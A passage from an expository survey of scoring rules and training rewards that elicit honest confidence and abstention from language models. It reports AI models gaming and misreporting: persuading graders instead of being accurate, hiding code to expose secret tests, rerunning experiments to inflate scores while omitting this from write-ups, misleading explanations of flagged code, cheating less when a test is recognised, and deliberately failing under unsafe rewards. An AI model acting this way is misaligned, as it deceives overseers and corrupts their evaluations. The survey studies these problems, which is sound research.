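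The principal can learn only the average from the forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no rule of this kind can strictly reward honesty about other features, such as the variance of the profit or the chance of a particular disaster, because any such reward would favor options whose results are easy to predict. A principal who worries about disasters has to count them as losses in $y$. The principal can also have one expert recommend an option and another forecast its result. If the first expert's recommendation is final, the principal can safely pay the second the Brier score for the forecast, since the second has no say in the decision.

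Shares reward good advice, but they are poor at screening out advisers who know nothing useful. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a rule that strictly rewards honesty pays even experts whose information is worthless. The principal could charge for the shares. If the option it would choose without advice earns 5 on average, it could sell 10% of the project for 0.55. An adviser who knows of an option worth 6 would gain 0.05, and one who knows nothing would lose 0.05 by endorsing the principal's choice. But an adviser who knows that the principal's choice is the best one would also lose 0.05, and so refuses for the same reason as the agent who knows that a coin is fair.

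Chen, Kash and colleagues found that the principal can get around these limits by choosing at random, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen. For example, the principal might take the recommended option 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time, then divide the score of the forecast about the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. The forecast about the other option is scored only 1% of the time, but its score is multiplied by 100, so on average the scores are the same as if the principal had tested both forecasts. The principal has to accept occasional bad decisions and very uneven payments, but with AI models it can sometimes avoid both. If a model recommends one of two patches, the principal can run both on a copy of the program and see how the rejected one performs too.

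### Requiring evidence as well as the right answer

An agent guessing between two answers is right half the time, so examiners often give credit only to students who show their work. Dasgupta and Xia, in *Screening Knowledge with Verifiable Evidence*, ask when this is the best test. In their model, a candidate collects evidence for and against a statement, and the examiner later learns whether it is true. The candidate can hide evidence but can't make it up.

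In their example, a firm hires a consultant to advise on an investment and then decides whether to keep the consultant. A good consultant finds more data than a bad one, and a larger share of it points the right way. Suppose each attempt to find data succeeds 60% of the time for a good consultant and 50% for a bad one, and that 90% of a good consultant's data points the right way, compared with 70% for a bad one. Finding data that points the wrong way is then stronger evidence of a bad consultant than finding nothing. It leaves the odds that the consultant is good half as high as they would be after an attempt that found nothing.

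The firm would therefore like to demand more supporting evidence from consultants who also have contrary evidence. But a consultant with six items in favor and three against would then show only the six. Dasgupta and Xia prove that the best test ignores contrary evidence in a symmetric setting where the firm never wants to guarantee that it will keep a consultant whatever the answer turns out to be. The consultant passes if the answer is right and comes with a minimum amount of supporting evidence.

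If good consultants found data 80% of the time instead of 60%, nobody would have a reason to hide anything. Misleading data would still be more common from bad consultants, but the odds that a consultant is good would be a third higher after misleading data than after an attempt that found nothing, because bad consultants would find nothing much more often than good ones.

In a later version, Dasgupta and Xia find that the best test passes candidates with a great deal of evidence and fails those with very little, whether or not their answers are right. Correctness matters only for candidates in between. For some examiners, the best test is a true-false question that doesn't use the evidence.

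When the agent is an AI model, the important assumption is that it can't make evidence up. This is reasonable for a test log that the principal's own computer produced or a quotation that the principal can look up, but not for an explanation that the model wrote itself. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports a similar contrast in reviews of AI-written research papers. An automated reviewer could not be trusted on its own, while peer review that considered the underlying artifacts exposed three kinds of failure.

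### Persuading the grader

The principal often observes only whether a person or another model approves of the work. Suppose a grader approves 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and a model is correct 60% of the time. The model can raise its approval rate by becoming more accurate or by learning to write more persuasively.

| Model | Correct | Approved | Correct among approved answers |
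|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| More accurate | 80% | 70% | 91% |
| More persuasive (the grader approves 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones) | 60% | 82% | 66% |

The model earns the larger reward by persuading, which also makes approval less informative. In the table of measurements, this designer has only a coarse measure of the facts, which the model can influence.

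*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found this effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on a reward meant to reflect human judgments. The researchers compared an imperfect reward of this kind with one given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Rewarding correctness made the models more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. Under the imperfect reward, approval rose much more, and people accepted wrong work more often. Question-answering models trained on the accurate reward had no incentive to explain their answers well, so evaluators often marked those answers "unsure". A grader may therefore prefer the less accurate of two models.

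More recent models can work out what a grader rewards from its scores alone. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a limited number of scores from a model judge whose criteria were hidden. The agents had to find instructions for producing text that the judge would rate highly. Frontier models improved as they received more scores, although Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best performer with few scores, did not improve further when given the largest number. The agents were assigned to seek high scores, so the experiment measures their ability to learn what a grader rewards, not their inclination to exploit it.

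Persuasion works less well on automatic tests, but a model may be able to get around them. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating, and METR detected more of it than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In some cases the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. A contract that rewarded the model for passing the tests would also have rewarded this cheating.

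Research is especially hard to check because the agent both runs the experiments and writes the report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method, which apparently copied older techniques, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable's method brought no improvement.

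Both write-ups suggested otherwise. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also described the models' methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or already existed. Owen and Bye leave open how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

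Reruns can raise a reported score without improving the method, because the best of several noisy results tends to be better than a typical one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs of a useless method is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. A principal that pays for the best reported score therefore rewards reruns. It could instead run the final method again itself and pay only for that new score, which earlier lucky runs can't improve.

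A model's explanation of its work can also mislead someone checking for cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tentative tests in which an automated grader flagged some of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions. The model's explanations at first made the flags look like grader errors, but the numbers in the code differed from those in the explanations, and the differences changed what the solutions did. In one environment, adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Inspections that the model can recognize may therefore find much less cheating than occurs in uninspected work.

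## Scoring rules as training rewards for language models

Answers that a computer can check, such as the solution to an equation, are the easiest to reward. Developers train language models on questions with such answers using *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model works through a question, and a program compares its final answer with the known one and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A common training procedure, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

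Under this reward, guessing has a higher expected value than abstaining. A model with a 2% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.02 if it answers and 0 if it says "I don't know." If seven of eight sampled answers are "I don't know" and the eighth is a lucky guess, training makes the guess more likely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows that abstaining is never the best response to a grader that scores every response 1 or 0 and scores abstentions 0, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined grade this way.

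The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors. Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and models, so the incentive to guess affects those choices as well as the training reward.

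Kalai and colleagues argue that models face questions they can only guess at, even if their training data contain no errors. For example, a model trained only to predict text can't infer a person's birthday from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in its data appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but rewarding only correct answers teaches it to keep guessing.

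### When the forecaster controls the event

One remedy is to make the model state its confidence and score that too. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence, as in the Brier score. At a stated confidence of 0.8, a right answer scores 0.96 and a wrong one scores −0.64.

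A language model that forecasts whether its own answer is right also chooses that answer, whereas a weather forecaster can't control the weather. If the Brier score were the only reward, the model could give an obviously wrong answer to every mathematics question, state a confidence of 0, and get a perfect score.

The reward for correctness has to outweigh this temptation. Suppose the answer is right with probability $p$, the model states a confidence of $q$, and the Brier penalty has weight $k$. The expected reward is

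$$p - k\left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = p - kp(1-p) - k(q-p)^2.$$

Honesty about confidence removes the last term and leaves $p - kp(1-p)$.

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier score alone | Correctness and Brier, $k = 1$ | Correctness and Brier, $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (wrong on purpose) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
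| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

At $k = 1$, the reward that Damani and colleagues use, the expected reward is $p^2$. This increases with $p$, so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for one with a 30% chance.

At $k = 2$, any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right has a negative expected reward. At $p = 0.3$, the model's expected reward is −0.12 if it does its best and 0 if it fails on purpose. Unlike an agent that hides its ability in order to get easier tests or looser limits, this model benefits on the same question that it fails.

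### What the combined reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on two passages of text. They removed one or both passages from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence.

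| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier, $k = 1$ | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point and almost eliminated the calibration error. Correctness-only training gave 63% accuracy and a 37% calibration error, the same results as a model with that accuracy that always states 100% confidence. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. With the Brier term, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time. This second measure matters because a model can have a low calibration error without distinguishing between its answers at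 all, like the forecaster who always says 0.5.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. When the correctness-only model had to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

The results in mathematics were less impressive. Accuracy was again almost the same (72.7% with the Brier term and 72.9% without), and the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. But a separate model, trained to judge the answers of the model trained only for correctness, matched this calibration error and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar datasets, the model trained on HotpotQA with the Brier term still had a calibration error of 0.21 and sometimes gave high confidence to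 several incompatible answers to the same question.

### Conditions for a safe reward

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards never make deliberate failure pay. Let a right answer with stated confidence $c$ earn $f(c)$ and a wrong one earn $g(c)$, where both functions are smooth. The reward is safe if it meets three conditions:

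- The ratios $f'(c)/(c-1)$ and $g'(c)/c$ are equal at every confidence.
- This common ratio is never positive, so greater confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one.
- At the lowest confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one: $f(0) \ge g(0)$.

The first two conditions make honesty about confidence optimal, as under any proper scoring rule. The third is necessary because the model controls whether its answer is right. Let $V(p)$ be the expected reward of an honest model whose answer is right with probability $p$. Its slope is

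$$V'(p) = f(p) - g(p).$$

Because $V$ is convex, its slope is smallest at $p = 0$. If the slope there isn't negative, $V$ never decreases, so trying harder never lowers the expected reward. Under the Brier score alone, $V$ falls as $p$ rises from 0 to 0.5. This is harmless in forecasting rain, because the forecaster can't affect the weather, but a model can always reduce its own probability of success $p$ to 0.

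For the combined reward, $f(0) = 1-k$ and $g(0) = 0$, so it is safe exactly when $k$ is at most 1. The logarithmic rule is harder to make safe. If a correctness reward of 1 accompanies a logarithmic score with weight $k$, the slope is

$$V'(p) = 1 + k\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which falls without limit as $p$ approaches 0. However small the weight, there are some questions hard enough for deliberate failure to pay. With a weight of 1, these are all the questions on which the model has less than about a 65% chance. Tan and colleagues get around this by limiting how low the stated confidence can go. A weight of $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19, is safe for confidences above 1/203.

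The same reasoning covers the reward in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), which scores several answers at once. Given a patient's symptoms, a model might answer tuberculosis at 0.4, pneumonia at 0.3 and bronchitis at 0.3. It earns 1 for each correct diagnosis, minus the average squared error of the three confidences. The Brier penalty on each diagnosis therefore has a weight of only 1/3, and the model gains nothing by adding a deliberately wrong diagnosis. On the medical dataset, though, the first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained to give just one.

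### The reward as a menu of bets

Under the threshold rule in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, so answering raises a model's expected score only if its confidence is above $t$. With a single threshold, the principal learns only whether the model's confidence is above $t$.

To learn how confident the model is, the principal can offer a bet at every threshold between 0 and 1 and treat a stated confidence of $c$ as accepting all the bets with thresholds below $c$. Suppose the bet at threshold $t$ adds $2(1-t)$ to the reward for a right answer and subtracts $2t$ for a wrong one. A model with a 60% chance of being right would value three of these bets as follows.

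| Threshold | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Expected value at $p = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | −0.6 |

The model wants the first two bets but not the third, and by stating 0.6 it accepts exactly those with a positive expected value. Averaging over all the thresholds gives the total reward for a right and a wrong answer:

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2, \qquad -\int_0^c 2t\,dt = -c^2.$$

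Damani and colleagues use these rewards, correctness plus the Brier score with $k = 1$. Their reward is therefore also a menu of bets, and the model chooses how far down the menu to go.

Tan and colleagues prove that every continuous, nonnegative weighting of the thresholds produces a safe reward. They also prove the converse, that every safe reward is a menu weighted in this way plus fixed payments for right and wrong answers, with the payment for a right answer at least as large as the payment for a wrong one.

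The combined reward with weight $k$ equals $k$ times the menu, plus $1-k$ for every right answer. When $k$ is too large, the second term becomes a penalty for being right. At $k = 1/2$, the model gets a half-size menu and a bonus of 0.5 for a right answer, while at $k = 2$ it gets a double-size menu and a penalty of 1. The Brier score alone is the ordinary menu with the same penalty of 1, which a model can avoid by making sure its answer is wrong.

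### Models that learned to fail on purpose

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions by training small models under different rewards. One test used Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct and their own version of HotpotQA with missing passages. The table gives the model's accuracy after training.

| Reward | Both needed passages present | One missing | Both missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
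| Correctness and Brier, $k = 1$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier, $k = 2$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At $k = 2$, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on the easiest questions and more than half on the hardest, as the theory predicts for a model that stops trying to answer questions it is unlikely to get right. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The logarithmic reward did more damage, consistent with its higher break-even point. When trained on the Brier or logarithmic score alone, this model gave at most 3 right answers in 10,000 on each of the study's four datasets.

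Models did not always learn to fail when the reward gave them an incentive to. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy fell to almost zero at $k = 2$. On BigMath, another mathematics dataset, it stayed within half a percentage point of the correctness-only result, even though the model solved only about a third of the hard questions and could have gained by giving up on many of them. A newer model, Qwen 3 (4B), did not fail on purpose on DeepMath-103K either. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines whether a model learns to exploit the loophole. They also warn that a developer could miss the behavior entirely if the model gives up on some questions while its overall accuracy rises.

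Models often failed by declining to answer, which counted as a wrong answer in these experiments. With both passages missing, Qwen 3 (4B) declined to answer 53% of questions at $k = 2$, compared with 6% under the correctness-only reward. For Gemma 4 (E2B), a small Google model, the figures were 67% and 0.3%.

Even at the safe weight of 1, Qwen 3 (4B) abstained on 25% of these questions, and its accuracy on them was 18.9% instead of 21.3%. One possible reason is that $p^2$ is almost flat near zero, so attempting the hardest questions earns very little reward. If a model has a 5% chance of being right, its expected reward for trying is only 0.0025, compared with about 0.026 at $k = 1/2$.

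A safe reward doesn't guarantee successful training either. In some runs, the 3-billion-parameter model settled on a confidence of about 10% for every answer, even as its accuracy kept improving. In one case it correctly named a television company, said that one of the passages stated the answer directly, and gave a confidence of 10. Tan and colleagues think the model was probably using a scale of 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100. They repeated these runs and reported the new results. Training two Llama models on BigMath collapsed under every reward they tried, safe or not.

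### Training models to abstain

A model can learn to either answer or abstain on each question instead of stating a confidence. TruthRL gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above 1/2. Users who need a different threshold would need a model trained with different rewards.

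*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* trains one model to follow whatever threshold the prompt states. An earlier attempt used the same rule with random thresholds, but the model behaved almost identically at all of them. The paper attributes much of this failure to GRPO's division of the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. Suppose half the sampled answers are right and half are wrong. At a threshold of 0.5 the rewards are 1 and −1, and at 0.9 they are 1 and −9. Subtracting the group average turns them into ±1 and ±5. The division then turns both pairs into ±1, so the larger penalty has no extra effect.

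Leaving out the division restores the difference, but the penalty then grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1, so questions with high thresholds can dominate training. The researchers solve this by gradually scaling down the rewards at high thresholds, until a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$. These are the same bets as in the menu, but half the size and offered one at a time.

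After a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was trained with this method, its average abstention rate on eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49% as the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% required at the highest threshold. Models trained with TruthRL or the earlier method hardly changed as the threshold rose.

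Abstention can also stop a model from learning. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 for success, $c$ for a safe fallback such as abstaining, and 0 for an error. This creates the same incentives as a threshold of $c$. In one experiment, a small neural network could either solve a maze or walk to a nearby safe square. The network rarely solved the maze at first, so with standard training and a fallback reward of 0.3 or more, going to the safe square earned more on average. The network soon went there every time, which left it with no more successes to learn from. When the fallback reward was 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square.

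Their solution is to maximize

$$(1-c)\log P(\text{success}) + c\log\left(1 - P(\text{error})\right)$$

for each task. The first term becomes very negative if the model stops succeeding, which keeps some pressure on it to try. Suppose an attempt at a task succeeds with a fixed probability $s$. The formula is highest when the model always tries if $s$ is at least $c$, and otherwise tries a fraction $(1-c)/(1-s)$ of the time. At $c = 0.8$ and $s = 0.3$, that is about 29% of the time, whereas a model that maximized the plain expected reward would never try. The occasional attempts cause some errors, but they also give the model a chance to improve.

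Arora and colleagues also trained language models on mathematics problems, with instructions ranging from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model had therefore learned to abstain on most of the problems it would have got wrong. Still, by these figures, at most about two thirds of its remaining answers were right, below the 80% needed for answering to earn more reward on average than abstaining. In tests on models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, this method produced more successes and fewer errors than training with Damani and colleagues' reward and then discarding low-confidence answers.

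### Screening answers, not models

All of these rewards encourage a model to mark which of its answers are likely to be right, but they don't make an able model accept the contract and a weak one refuse it. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and another 40% of the time, and each states its confidence accurately. With $k = 1$, the first earns 0.81 per question on average and the second 0.16. Refusing earns nothing, so both would accept.

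An entry fee of 0.5 per question would separate capable models from imitators if each model could refuse the whole scheme. Models can't refuse in training, and under GRPO the fee would have no effect, because a fee charged on every answer cancels when the group's average reward is subtracted. A fee that the model can avoid by abstaining does affect training, but it again works on one question at a time. With $k = 1$ and a fee of 0.25 for answering, the model gains by answering when $p^2$ exceeds 0.25, so the fee sets a threshold of 0.5 on $p$.

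A low stated confidence also doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from the question or from the model's limitations. A model might state 50% because the passage it needs is missing, or because it has the passage and can't follow it. If half of its answers are right in both cases, it earns the same reward, although a better model would do no better in the first case and might be right every time in the second.

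## Whether a model responds to the payoffs it is offered

An entry fee keeps weak agents out only if they understand the terms, care about the payment and can refuse. These assumptions are reasonable for a consultant or a fund manager, but each one needs testing for an AI model. The results can differ between a payoff stated in a prompt and a reward used in training.

### The number in the prompt

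*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether open models follow the threshold rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. The journal version of that rule awards $t$ points for an abstention instead of deducting $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, which is equivalent but on a different scale.

Moon tested 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They came from three stages in the post-training of four open models: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The prompt asked a short factual question and stated the rule. In some runs, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average abstention rate on 500 questions.

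| | No rule | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.75$ | $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed abstention with the line in place (−0.8 percentage points) and lowered it by 5.5 points without the line, although a higher threshold should have raised it.

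Other changes of wording also mattered more than the value of the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, stating the rule as points won and lost led to 24% abstention, and two paraphrases led to 35% and 10%. Inviting the model to say "I don't know", with no threshold, led to 55%.

A model can abstain often without following the rule, so Moon also checked individual questions. If a model follows the rule and its beliefs stay the same, it can't decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, the average checkpoint made such inconsistent decisions on 13.5% of questions, and the final version of OLMo 3 did so on 40%. These inconsistencies don't prove that the models ignored the rule, because the stated threshold might change a model's estimate of its chances.

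With the line, the models rarely made inconsistent decisions. Even abstaining on nearly everything would comply with the rule if the models believed that almost all their answers had less than a 50% chance of being right, but that belief would be far too pessimistic. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true and used questions with known answers to turn its response into a realistic probability. If the models had answered whenever this probability was above 0.5, they would have answered 46% of the questions and gotten 71% of those right.

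Without the extra line, all 12 checkpoints lost points on average at a threshold of 0.75, where a wrong answer loses 3 points. They would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

### Giving the model the odds

A model could break the rule because it can't judge how likely it is to be correct or because it doesn't compare that probability with the threshold. To separate these causes, Moon showed each checkpoint its own earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. If the stated probability is 0.7, a model that follows the rule gives the answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstains when it is 0.9. The checkpoints averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

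The final version of OLMo 3 at least moved in the right direction as the threshold rose. With thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, it became more likely to answer than to abstain at stated probabilities of about 55%, 64% and 68%, respectively. The choices of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability, so the test doesn't fully isolate how they compared that probability with the threshold.

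When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average score rose to 0.18, and two of the Tulu 3 checkpoints reached about 0.5. Some models can therefore partly apply the rule to numbers alone but mostly fail to apply it to their own answers. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 (14 billion parameters each), show the same gap. They scored 0.46 and 0.31 when told the probability, but on ordinary questions with the extra line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

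A good score is also weak evidence that a model follows the rule. OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters gained 0.33 points per question at a threshold of 0.75. It was good at choosing which questions to answer, but it barely responded to the threshold, abstaining on 40%, 36% and 37% of questions as the threshold rose.

### Teaching a model to use the number

Moon then trained OLMo 3 to answer or abstain according to the realistic probabilities, with the rule stated at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a threshold it had not seen, even though it should answer more questions at a lower threshold. Training on four thresholds worked better, with the model answering 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75.

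Even so, the learned caution depended on the wording. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, both trained models answered about 93% of questions at 0.75. Reinforcement learning for explicit confidence targets did teach a model to abstain more as the stated threshold rose, so training can make models use the threshold. But a developer would need to test the trained model under many wordings.

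Another option is to apply the threshold outside the model, by showing an answer only if its estimated probability of being right is high enough. The model then doesn't need to respond to payoffs. Raising the threshold always reduces the number of answers shown, but the benefit depends on good estimates. When Moon calibrated the estimates on one set of questions and applied them to more obscure questions with a threshold of 0.75, the scores were worse than for abstaining every time.

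### Larger models

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, the payoffs and varied them by factors of 100. Each time the model abstained, they asked for its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer.

| Payoff for right / wrong / abstaining | Confidence above which answering pays | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
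|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 10% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 9% |
| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 6% |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | none | 78% | 32% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 made almost no difference. The reward for abstaining had a larger effect, but far smaller than it would have on an agent that maximized its points. In the last row, abstaining earns 40 and a right answer earns 1, so such an agent would never answer. GPT-5 mini still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right.

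Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number also changed little. An agent that maximizes points should behave this way, but so would a model that ignores the size of the payoffs. By contrast, adding five general principles to the prompt, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence", cut the share of questions answered from 68% to 56%.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found a clearer response to stated thresholds in GPT-4o. They measured its confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then told it to abstain whenever its confidence was below a threshold that they varied from 0 to 100%. It abstained more as the threshold rose. Their fitted model implies that, at a confidence of $c$ percent, GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold is about

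$$1.8c - 97.6,$$

leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty. A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch at a threshold of $c$. GPT-4o needs about 60% confidence to answer at a threshold of 10%, and about 82% at a threshold of 50%. At 90%, it is more likely to abstain than answer even when fully confident. The switch is also gradual, so these figures are only midpoints.

Kumaran and colleagues also showed that a model's confidence partly determines whether it abstains. They extracted patterns of internal activity from high-confidence or low-confidence answers and added them to the activity of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. Its abstention rate ranged from 66.5% under the strongest low-confidence pattern to 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence one. The threshold instruction that had worked on GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases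 and used one that did produce abstentions.

These models were following an instruction to abstain, and the prompt mentioned no points, so the experiment shows that a model can use a threshold but not that it responds to payoffs. The rule Moon tested is similarly ambiguous because it combines the payoff with an instruction to abstain below $t$.

Kalai and colleagues applied their rule to four frontier models on a test of obscure facts. All four abstained more often as the threshold rose. Moon reports the models' average scores on a scale where abstaining earns 0.

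| Model | Points per question at $t = 0.75$ | Points per question at $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Each model would have scored higher by never answering. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model that gets 40% of the questions right, gets 15% wrong and skips the rest loses an average of 0.95 points per question.

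The small models' near-total lack of response to the threshold therefore doesn't extend to frontier models. Moon also found, in three model families, that the larger model responded more when told its probability of being right. Wording does seem to affect larger models too, as the results for Gemma and GPT-5 mini show. The four frontier models date from 2025, and newer ones may follow thresholds more closely. A designer who relies on a stated payoff would need to check that the model responds to it, by changing the number while keeping the wording fixed.

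### Why a flat fee does nothing in training

A training reward can change a model that has never read the reward scheme. Policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that most increases its expected reward. If the model gives response $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y)$ and that response earns $r(y)$, the direction is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y) = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y).$$

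Adding a constant $k$ to every reward adds

$$k\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = k\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = k\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Adding the same constant $k$ to every reward favors no response over another, because the probabilities of the responses always add up to 1. An entry fee is a negative $k$. It can vary from question to question, as long as it is the same for every response to a given question. With a finite sample of responses, the constant can make individual updates noisier, but its average effect is still zero.

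A fee works only if the model can avoid it by responding differently. The table starts from TruthRL's rewards, under which answering raises the expected reward when the chance of being right, $p$, is above 0.5.

| Fee of 0.5 | Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| On every response | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only on answers | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

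In the last row, answering is worth $2p - 1.5$ and abstaining is still worth 0, so the threshold rises to 0.75. If the model had no way to abstain, even this fee would apply to every response and so would not affect the model's behavior.

Scaling up every reward doesn't help either when the training procedure normalizes rewards. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels any factor that multiplies every reward. A fee on answers still has an effect after normalization, as long as the group includes an abstention. For example, in a group with one right answer, one wrong answer and one abstention, the normalized rewards are 1.22, −1.22 and 0 without a fee. With a fee of 0.5 on answers, they are 0.98, −1.37 and 0.39, so training now encourages the abstention.

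In the economic models, larger payments can motivate an expert to do costly research because the expert bears the cost outside the contract. A model in training bears no such cost, so if the designer wants it to economize on computation, the reward has to include a penalty for computation. Only the size of that penalty relative to the other rewards matters.

### Selection instead of acceptance

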